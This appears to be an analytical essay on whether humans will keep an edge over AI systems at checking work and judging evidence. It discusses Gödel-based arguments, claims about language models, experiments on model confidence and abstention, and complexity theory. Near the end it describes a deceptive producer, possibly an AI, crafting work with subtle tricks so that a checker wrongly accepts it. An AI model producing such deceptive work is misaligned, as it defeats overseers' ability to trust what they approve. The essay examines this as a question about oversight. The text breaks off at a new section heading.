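# Whether human advantages over machines in verification and epistemic judgement will last

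## What verification and epistemic judgement are, and what it means for an advantage to last

Verification means deciding whether a claim, proof, program or other piece of work is correct, while generation means producing it. A diner who re-adds the figures on a restaurant bill is verifying what the waiter generated. Epistemic judgement is broader. It means weighing evidence, setting one's confidence by it, and withholding a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. For example, a parent who hears from one neighbour that the school will close tomorrow might think the rumour is more likely true than not, but still tell her children that she doesn't know yet.

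People have long thought of these abilities as human strengths. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared people with machines in a list that put inductive reasoning and the exercise of judgement on the human side. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, a later survey of engineering students, quotes his aim of finding what people do better than "present-day machines" and mentions the common complaint that the list is out of date.

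The machines that now put the list in doubt are mostly large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text in a very large collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. They then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an objective test, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this second stage post-training.

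Verification covers very different kinds of work. Adding up a restaurant bill is a bounded check, meaning that it follows a fixed procedure that ends, and a diner can do it without knowing how to run a restaurant. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, contrasts such checks with those that require as much competence as doing the work. Its example is a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it, and so may struggle to tell whether a machine's argument from that definition is valid. An advantage in bounded checks, whether held by humans or machines, does not carry over to checks that require this competence.

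*Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2011) shows that epistemologists, who study the philosophy of knowledge, recognise a third option besides believing or disbelieving a claim, although their field is commonly pictured as allowing only those two. The third option is to suspend judgement, which differs from having no opinion. Someone who has never wondered whether the number of stars is even has no opinion about it, while someone who has considered the question and found no evidence either way has suspended judgement for a reason. A program that prints "I don't know" after every long question has not suspended judgement in this sense, because it is responding to the question's length and not to the evidence.

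### Four claims about a lasting advantage

"People will always be better at checking than machines" can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject often switch between them without saying so.

The claim that a human advantage will last can be a claim of principle, that no machine of any design could ever verify or judge as well as a person. Only this claim, if true, guarantees a durable advantage in the strict sense, which is a human lead that more training, data, computing power or better design would not remove. No number of machine failures can establish it, because the next machine may succeed. It needs an argument that identifies something checking requires and shows that no machine can have it. A single machine that does the work as well as the best people, on material new to it, is enough to refute the claim. Some philosophers hold instead that machines do not judge at all,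 whatever their answers look like. That view is compatible with any test score, so it does not predict whether people or machines will catch more errors.

The design claim is narrower. It holds that machines built the way language models are now built cannot do the work, however large they grow. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that more data and more parameters refine a model's predictions of text without changing the kind of computation it performs. The best evidence for a design claim would be a weakness that stays the same size as developers add data and computing power, and disappears only when they change the design. A proof that the training method itself rewards the error would also be evidence. A weakness that shrinks steadily in successive models of the same design would count against the claim.

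Much then depends on what "the same design" covers. A model that can search a library or run a program before it replies could be described as either a text predictor with tools or a different machine. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat such tools as layers on top of an unchanged core. That reading is defensible, but anyone who makes a design claim should say in advance which additions would amount to a new design. Otherwise they can credit every success to an addition, and no result could count against the claim.

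Fitts's phrase "present-day machines" makes the more modest claim that machines cannot do the work yet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists knowing when one is wrong among the "clear and lasting human advantages", but also says that the human advantage has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark. These statements are consistent only if "lasting" means "still there". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) more carefully describes people's advantage where nobody can state the probabilities as "strictly provisional".

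A fair test of people against current models is good evidence for or against a "not yet" claim, but it soon goes out of date, because a human win provides little evidence about later models. A series of tests over several years shows a trend, which can support a forecast but cannot show that a gap will never close. A gap that has closed on one task may also remain open on another.

The last claim is that people may keep the role of checking and deciding even if machines do it better, because of what the alternatives cost, whom the public trusts, or whom the law holds liable. To ask a clear question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, had to separate this role from ability, so it told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

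Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give nine reasons why a legislator might want a person involved in an automated decision. Two are to correct the system's errors and to take over when it breaks down. Most of the others have little to do with accuracy. A person can give reasons that make a decision acceptable, protect the dignity of those it affects, take the blame, slow the process down, or keep a job. They note that a regulator may want a human involved regardless of performance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, propose records that show later users which pieces of a machine's reasoning a person has validated, and who that person was. Users could then question that person and perhaps hold them legally liable.

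Evidence for the role claim has to come from statutes, insurance terms, wages and the conduct of organisations. The strongest evidence would be institutions keeping people on a task after machines had clearly overtaken them at it. Cases where institutions handed the task over and nobody objected would count against the claim. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on knowledge work, describes both possibilities. Organisations could make checking a recognised human profession, or they could build chains of AI systems that check one another and call in a person only for uncertain or high-stakes decisions. The outcome depends partly on choice, so no accuracy test can predict it. Conversely, a law that requires a doctor's signature is no evidence that the doctor finds more mistakes than a machine would.

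### How to score a checker

Any test of a checker needs a ground truth, a record of what is right or wrong. This is easy to get for a restaurant bill, but nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a research paper. Testers therefore rely on expert opinion, errors they have inserted themselves, or what later events reveal.

Using expert opinion as the standard causes a problem when testing whether machines have overtaken experts. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that people are better than any model trained on those labels. When the model is right and the expert is wrong, the model is marked wrong. The paper develops a way to estimate accuracy from imperfect human labels alone, but it works only under certain assumptions. A simpler remedy is to have a third party settle disagreements between the model and the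 expert, using a method that favours neither.

Given a ground truth, testers can compute a checker's recall, which is the share of the real errors that it finds, and its precision, which is the share of the items it flags that are real errors. Neither number is very informative alone. For example, a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 45 of the false claims and misses 5. It also flags 10% of the 950 true claims, which adds 95 false alarms. Only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, so its precision is 32%. About two in three flags are false alarms, even though the checker is right about 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

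The culprit is the base rate, the share of claims that are false to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 10% throughout, precision changes as follows:

| False claims per 1,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
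| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A checker that looks excellent on a test in which half the claims are false can be close to unusable in a field where only one in a hundred is false. Precision measured on a test is therefore a poor guide to real work unless the test has a similar share of false claims.

The percentage of correct verdicts is an even worse guide. In the original example, the checker gives the right verdict on 900 claims out of 1,000. A checker that approves everything is right on 950 but finds none of the false claims. Of the 860 claims the original checker lets through, only 5 are false, so a reader who trusts an unflagged claim is wrong about 0.6% of the time, against 5% before any checking. Whether that improvement is worth 95 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how much work it takes a person to look into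 each alarm.

Recall and precision measure the quality of verdicts, while calibration measures how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she uses. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella that day. A test of judgement should therefore also measure whether someone is more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

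Calibration matters most for deciding when to withhold a verdict. Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a right verdict, takes away nine for a wrong one, and gives nothing for "I don't know". A verdict with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 90%. A checker that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will give a verdict when it should withhold one, and will lose one point on average. A less knowledgeable checker would do better under this rule if its confidence matched its accuracy.

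### Better than which people?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test as the machine, under stated conditions. Published baselines often leave the group and the conditions vague. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces a much-quoted figure for human accuracy in image recognition to a single annotator, who trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. In 2015 a research team used this score to declare that a machine had surpassed people at the task for the first time.

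Language tests have had similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had arrived at the human scores on popular benchmarks. On almost all the tasks in one well-known collection, people had answered a small sample of the questions while the systems answered the full set. Some human scores came from a majority vote among several annotators and others from an average of individuals, so outscoring humans did not mean the same thing on every task. Hourly pay was low on some tasks and undisclosed on others. The answer keys also contained mistakes, which a system can learn to reproduce in a way that a careful person cannot.

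The time people are given also changes the result. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures, varying how long each picture stayed on the screen and whether the question came before it. Some models beat people under one set of conditions and lost to them under another. Very few of the benchmark reports reviewed in the paper specified which conditions had applied. The human baseline can vary even more when the task is checking a proof or a research paper, because a referee might have an afternoon or a month.

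Performance also depends on tools. A reviewer who can rerun the analysis, search the literature and write to a colleague can check a paper better than the same reviewer with only the printed page. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to report how long the human participants had, what resources they could use, what incentives they received, and how the human test differed from the model's.

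*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, fully describes its human baseline. Its organisers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the machines. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The organisers counted only the best human attempt per task, so the baseline is above the level of a typical expert. This makes it useful for testing whether machines can match strong researchers, but less useful to an employer choosing between a machine and an average applicant.

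Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, looked at contests between people and AI in games, where rules and scores are at least clear, and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. Fair comparison is unlikely to be easier in verification, so it is sensible to choose a baseline that fits the claim. An editor deciding who should screen submissions needs a baseline of the reviewers she can get, working the hours they will give. Someone who wants to refute a claim of principle should test the machine against the best experts available, with as much time and as many instruments as they ask for.

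## Arguments that machines cannot judge in principle

Philosophers and scientists have long tried to show that no machine could judge as people do. The best-known attempt starts from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A recent one, by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, starts from the way language models produce text.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic fails to prove at least one true statement of arithmetic.

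Gödel's proof constructs a statement, G, which means in effect "This system cannot prove G." Suppose the system proved G. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can express as arithmetic, so the system would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G means that no such proof exists, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

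The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough time and paper could therefore write it out as a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
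3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

An engineer could respond by adding the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a routine that adds Gödel sentences forever does not help, because a finite rule has to specify the routine, and Gödel's method then applies to the enlarged system.

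Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who wins this game beats only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He accepted that machines are superior in some respects and that the question they cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial", but he held that one difference was enough to show that minds are not machines.

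The weak step is the third. Gödel's reasoning proves only a conditional statement. If Con(*S*) means "system *S* is consistent" and G(*S*) is its Gödel sentence, then what a mathematician can prove is

Con(*S*) → G(*S*).

A machine can prove this too, because for the usual systems of arithmetic, *S* can carry out the reasoning itself. To drop the "if", the mathematician and the machine both need to know that *S* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove this from within *S*, because it could then combine the result with the conditional to prove G(*S*), which is impossible if *S* is consistent. But the mathematician has no general way of establishing consistency either, and Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof" of it.

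People do have good grounds for trusting that some formal systems are consistent. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of elementary number theory, and Lucas later cited this as a way to establish consistency from outside the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that such a proof relies on wider assumptions, which may themselves be inconsistent. A machine given those assumptions could also reproduce Gentzen's proof. The example therefore compares a person with stronger assumptions to a machine with weaker ones, whereas Lucas needs to show that a person can outdo any machine.

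Lucas needs to beat a machine that reproduces all of his own mathematical reasoning. To know that this machine is consistent, he has to know that he is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and step 2 no longer applies. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw on noticing them, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce any statement. This is a fair description of contradictions that people notice. But he also mentioned naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking until it turned out to be inconsistent, and he admitted that simple arithmetic could conceivably be inconsistent too. He finally argued that people must assume their own consistency if thought is to be possible,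 but even if they must, the assumption could be false.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system, and one that matched a human mathematician might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or people cannot comprehend the one that does. Gödel had concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable.

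C. H. Whiteley gave the simplest reply to Lucas in 1962, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves. It would be odd to infer from this that Lucas had a worse mind than his readers, and the same caution applies to inferring that a machine has a worse mind than a human because it cannot assert its own Gödel sentence.

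#### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and in 1994 gave it a form that does not require inspecting a particular machine. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. Adding the assumption that I am F gives a slightly larger system, F′, which is also sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, but if F captures all my reasoning, F′ should be able to prove whatever I can. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all my reasoning.

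According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers thought Penrose's argument was most vulnerable where it claims that I know I am sound, and tried to show that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890. Penrose's answer is that such mistakes can be corrected and are not part of what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found this notion too vague. It is also not much use for verification unless mathematicians can tell in advance which of their convictions are unassailable, which the readers of Kempe's proof could not do.

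#### What the argument would guarantee

If the Gödel argument were sound, the human advantage would hold in principle and so be durable in the strict sense, but it would be very small. For each machine, the argument produces one specially constructed sentence that the machine cannot prove. A referee instead decides whether the steps on the page follow from one another. A formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, already does this for proofs written in its own language. Refereeing papers is one particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and Lucas himself allowed that people could build a machine to simulate any such piece, though never all of mind-like behaviour.

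Lucas also accepted that people might build artificial minds. Turing had suggested that machines might become different in kind once they were complex enough. Lucas replied that anything which answered its Gödel question correctly would no longer count as a machine, and that its builders would have created a mind. So even on his view, something that people build could judge as well as they do.

### Language models as walks on a graph

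Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not rely on Gödel. Their argument concerns how a language model writes. It produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness. In symbols, the next token *w*ₜ₊₁ comes from the distribution

*P*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ).

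The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. They picture this as a random walk on a graph, in which the tokens are points and the probabilities determine each next step.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. On this account, the model usually answers "Canberra" because it is the likelier continuation, not because it is true. Adjusting the randomness changes how often "Sydney" comes up but adds no test of truth. Its proponents therefore regard fabricated answers as an expected product of the system, not a malfunction.

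They then divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with what a language model does in its place, and call the gap between the two a fault line. The table lists the seven pairs and, where they name one, an associated failure.

| Fault line | In people | In a language model | Associated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | A text prompt | Taking sarcasm or a threat literally |
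| Parsing | Recognising objects, people and intentions | Cutting text into tokens | Misreading a word cut in the wrong place |
| Experience | Memories, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations | Treating impossible events as plausible |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Computation without aims | Erratic moral verdicts after training on human feedback |
| Causality | Causal models and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise | Correlations in text | Poor answers about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes |
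| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own doubts and errors, and withholding judgement | Forced confidence | Never recognising that it does not know |
| Value | Personal values and a stake in the outcome | Prediction of probable text | None specific, since errors cost the model nothing |

They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having judged it. They say it persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated, because their objection is that nobody has evaluated the answer. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because they think a language model is not the kind of thing that could deserve trust as a judge.

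Epistemia is described as having an answer without doing the work of judging it, and much ordinary knowledge seems to fit that description. A patient who accepts a correct diagnosis without understanding it has also skipped that work. Proponents of the term would presumably reply that her doctor did it for her. Epistemia therefore differs from ordinary reliance on experts only if the model has evaluated nothing.

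### Which of these claims a test could refute

Some of the claims are about behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict", and that models cannot realise that they do not know something. If a model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers those it would get right, these claims are false or need qualifying.

Other claims are about the process behind a model's judgements, so no test score could refute them. Examples are that a model holds no beliefs, does not care about truth and has no stake in being right.

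The claim that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words, with no internal confidence signal behind it, concerns process, but researchers can test it by examining and altering what happens inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes among studies of the confidence models express, studies that look for confidence in their internal states, and studies of indicators of consciousness. Only the last group comes near the question of whether a model really judges, and even a model without consciousness might keep track of its own reliability.

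A model can reply "I don't know" even though it must always produce a token, because that reply is made of tokens too. The important question is whether it gives that reply because its answer would probably be wrong.

### Does predicting text rule out evaluating it?

Describing a model's output as a walk on a graph does not explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. One could describe a referee typing her report in the same way, since each possible next word has some probability given what she has typed so far. That description would be accurate but incomplete, and it would not imply that she had failed to read the paper.

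Suppose a model is given a new proof followed by the words "This proof is", and must assign probabilities to "valid" and "invalid". If it relies only on which word is more common, it will do no better than the base rate. To do better, it must respond to some difference between valid and invalid proofs. That difference could be superficial, such as clumsy notation in the invalid ones, or it could be the logic. The model is predicting a token in either case, so the fact that it predicts tokens does not imply that it does not evaluate the proof. Testers can find out which difference it responds to by giving it invalid proofs in elegant notation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend tests of this kind, in which the usual correlations no longer hold.

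Quattrociocchi and colleagues' premises also describe some language models better than others. They say that text generation optimises for fit with a distribution of text, not for correctness. This describes the first stage of training well. But developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass an objective test, and a plausible wrong answer gets no reward. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts statistical tendencies without giving a model goals of its own. Even if that is right, a model that developers have rewarded for correct answers has been optimised for correctness on those tasks. The reply is stronger where nobody can mark the answers, as with many judgements on thin evidence.

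Developers can also reward models for expressing their confidence honestly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its expressed confidence matches its internal confidence, as estimated from the consistency of its answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a training signal for accurate self-assessment has consistently improved this match. That a change in the reward can reduce forced confidence suggests that the architecture alone does not cause it.

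A model that accepts photographs and sound does not start from text alone, which affects the grounding premise. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that the model's access to the world is still "derivative", because it receives numerical summaries of images and does not explore its surroundings with a body. This difference is real, but its importance depends on the task. For example, an editor checking a submitted photograph for manipulation does not physically explore the scene either.

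Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people make judgements in a loop in which the world, other people and institutions correct their errors. A model with tools can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program, which puts it in such a loop, at least for that task. They regard tools as a partial remedy that supplies neither belief nor accountability, and warn that tools can make a model's answers more persuasive. They also object that a model cannot test a claim internally, but the institutions that correct people are external too. If outside correction counts towards human judgement, they need a further argument to show that it counts for nothing in a machine's.

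### A difference of degree?

Critics of the seven fault lines argue that people and AI systems differ in how well calibrated they are, not in kind. No finite reasoner can be certain about the future from past evidence, so each must act on uncertain evidence. On this view, people and AI systems both do so by comparing their confidence with a threshold. Above it they act or answer, and below it they hedge, look for more evidence or decline. The critics accept that people's confidence comes from learning from the consequences of their actions, while models' confidence comes from statistical patterns. But they say that AI systems following explicit protocols already do what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call impossible.

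This is a good reply to the claims about behaviour, but it is less convincing as an account of what judgement is. A thermostat also compares a signal with a threshold and acts on the result, and few people would say it judges the room to be cold. Someone who thinks judgement requires understanding or responsibility will not accept that following a threshold is enough, however good the calibration. The reply also assumes that models have a confidence signal and use it, which needs to be tested by experiment.

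### Evidence of internal signals of uncertainty

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models rely on such a signal when they decide not to answer. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured the probability each model put on its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

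GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, got 63.7% of the questions right in a first round where it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty or wording. The model was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-round confidence was 77%.

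A correlation like this could have some other cause, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the average difference between the two sets. The model became more confident on new questions when they added this difference to its activity, and less confident when they subtracted it. It abstained 66.5% of the time when they subtracted the most and 7.0% of the time when they added the most.

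The researchers defined confidence partly by how little probability the model put on abstaining, so the intervention may have pushed the model towards answering as well as raising its confidence. In their own statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in the rule for abstaining accounted for a quarter. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty.

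*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes up a confidence rating only when someone asks for one. The researchers looked at Gemma's internal activity at the line break just after its answer, before the request for a rating. Because the model processes text from left to right, activity at that point cannot depend on the request. They then transplanted this activity from a question where the model was unsure to one where it was confident. Its stated confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse transplant raised it, while swaps between two confident cases had no comparable effect. The activity also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. At least in this model, then, statements of doubt reflect an internal state that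 exists before anyone asks for a rating.

It is less clear how much the signal reveals about the model itself. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' actual performance. If each model knew its own strengths, a model that said yes to a question should usually have done better on it than a model that said no. After adjusting for some models being better overall, Moran and Whiting found that which model said yes hardly ever made a difference. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

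Mathematics looked like an exception, but the models trained to reason were solving the problems before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. The exclusion matters less for verification, because a careful human checker also tries the calculation before saying how sure she is. Moran and Whiting also mostly asked for a yes or no before any attempt, whereas Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in a particular answer. They found that this confidence predicted abstention even after controlling for how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly across repeated attempts. A model could be poor at predicting whether it will succeed and still detect that a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

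A model can have a good signal of which of its answers are right and still use it badly. In the first round of the abstention experiment, when one of GPT-4o's right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about nine times in ten. Yet when the model chose which questions to skip, it skipped more than half and raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. A simple rule that kept the answers with the highest confidence would probably have done much better.

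*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found a similar gap in a test of 12 models on equities, where the right response was often to decline. How often the models committed themselves varied by 48 percentage points across conditions, but the probabilities they stated barely changed, averaging 4.7 points from even odds at one end and 7.7 at the other. The models were committing themselves despite stating nearly even odds. Model size did not explain the failure. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes the same fault in systems that help officials decide benefit claims. Deciding a claim on insufficient evidence may leave a worker who qualifies without money, or lead the agency to pay and later demand the money back.

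These failures support a weaker version of the metacognitive fault line, in which models have some information about their own reliability but often fail to act on it. People have this failing too, and it is a matter of degree. Whether people or models are better calibrated is a separate question, which later tests address with scores.

### What Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer

They could say that the decision to withhold judgement in these experiments came from the experimenters. The instructions warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Given the same instructions, a Llama model abstained on only 4% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. When the researchers later told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, Gemma largely ignored the first wording, and the researchers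 had to try 20 others. People often demand stronger evidence when they notice that a decision is serious, without being told to. Quattrociocchi and colleagues include this sensitivity to stakes in human metacognition, and the experiments do not show that models have it.

This is a fair objection, but it narrows the claim from "models lack metacognition entirely" to "models do not set their own threshold according to the stakes". The narrower claim can be tested in the same way, and if later models do set their own threshold this way, the claim will have to be narrowed again.

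Those who hold that machines cannot judge in principle could also argue that an internal signal that predicts error is still only a statistical regularity, and that nothing in the model cares whether the answer is true. No experiment on abstention can refute this, but the argument gives no reason to expect people to catch errors that machines miss.

The argument from fault lines supports different kinds of lasting human advantage, depending on which part of it one accepts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write about "current LLM architectures", so their claims about behaviour, if sound, would support a design claim. The evidence already counts against the strongest of these claims, that models have no signal of their own uncertainty and cannot withhold an answer. Models' weakness in acting on that signal is a better candidate for a lasting human advantage, especially if it does not depend on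 model size, but it would have to persist when training changes.

If the claims about process are sound, they support keeping people as judges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want human review with clear accountability wherever the stakes are high. A newspaper that accepted this would keep an editor responsible for every story, even if a model caught more mistakes than the editor did.

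## Whether checking is easier than producing

An editor who stays responsible for stories that a machine writes has to be able to judge them. If checking is much easier than producing, she could keep judging them long after machines start writing stories she could never write, as a diner can judge a soup he couldn't cook. If checking takes the same skill as producing, her approval becomes a formality once machines write better than she does.

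It also matters how much easier checking is. Suppose it always takes a tenth of the effort of producing. A reviewer with 100 hours could then check work that would take a person 1,000 hours, but not work that would take a million. If checking takes a smaller share of that effort as tasks grow, she can keep up for much longer. Computer scientists have studied tasks of this kind for half a century, and most arguments about checking start from their results.

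### Sudoku and the class NP

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9×9 grid with some digits already printed. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Checking a completed grid means looking at 27 groups of nine cells and comparing the grid with the printed digits. Finding the solution can take a lot of trial and error. On larger grids, the work of checking grows modestly (a 16×16 puzzle has 48 groups of 16 cells), while the number of ways to fill the blanks grows far faster.

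Computer scientists call a procedure fast if its number of steps grows no more quickly than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast procedure can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence, of reasonable length, that a fast procedure can check. For example, "Does this grid puzzle have a solution?" is in NP because a fast procedure can check a completed grid.

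Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem herself. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything outside P. Most researchers believe it does, but Maier points out in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026) that nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. The question was still open in late November 2026.

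The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. Nobody knows a general way to show with a short piece of evidence that a puzzle has no solution. Software reviewers face a similar difficulty. They can prove that a program has a security flaw by giving an input that triggers it, but they usually have to certify that the program has no flaws, which is a claim about every possible input.

NP also contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For this reason, John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), objects to treating P ≠ NP as support for a general rule. Even if P ≠ NP is true, it shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems chosen for being easy to check.

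### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample to the general rule is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D in either case, so no such H can exist.

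Critics replied that this compares unequal tasks. The producer picks one program, while the checker has to handle any program that might be submitted. If the producer had to sort every possible program into those that halt and those that run forever, her task would also be impossible.

A checker can also reject any program she cannot follow and ask for a plainer one, or demand a proof that it halts. A program without loops or recursion always halts, and she can see that at a glance. A producer who only wants to supply a program that halts loses little by complying.

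Prime numbers provide a similar case. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes. Given only the product, deciding whether it has exactly two prime factors seems to require finding them, and nobody has published a fast way of doing this on an ordinary computer. But the check is hard only because the producer has withheld the two primes she used, and it becomes easy once she shares them.

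Wentworth answers that asking again does not help against a producer who is trying to deceive. Such a producer looks for work that the checker will wrongly accept, for example a program that seems sure to halt but contains a trick that keeps it running. The checker then has no reason to send it back.

One critic replied that someone else, perhaps another AI system, could point out the trick, and that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. This is plausible for any single flaw, but fixing every reported flaw does not show that none remain. Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice any tricks that were too subtle for them to recognise even after an explanation, so he regards the shortage of known examples as weak evidence against their existence. He offers juries as indirect evidence that people can hear a flaw explained and still not see it, although juries may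 be unreliable for other reasons.

The critics have the stronger argument about programs and mathematics, because whoever checks the work can require a proof that a formal proof checker accepts. Wentworth's case is stronger where nobody can write down what a proof would have to show.

### Wentworth and Christiano on delegation

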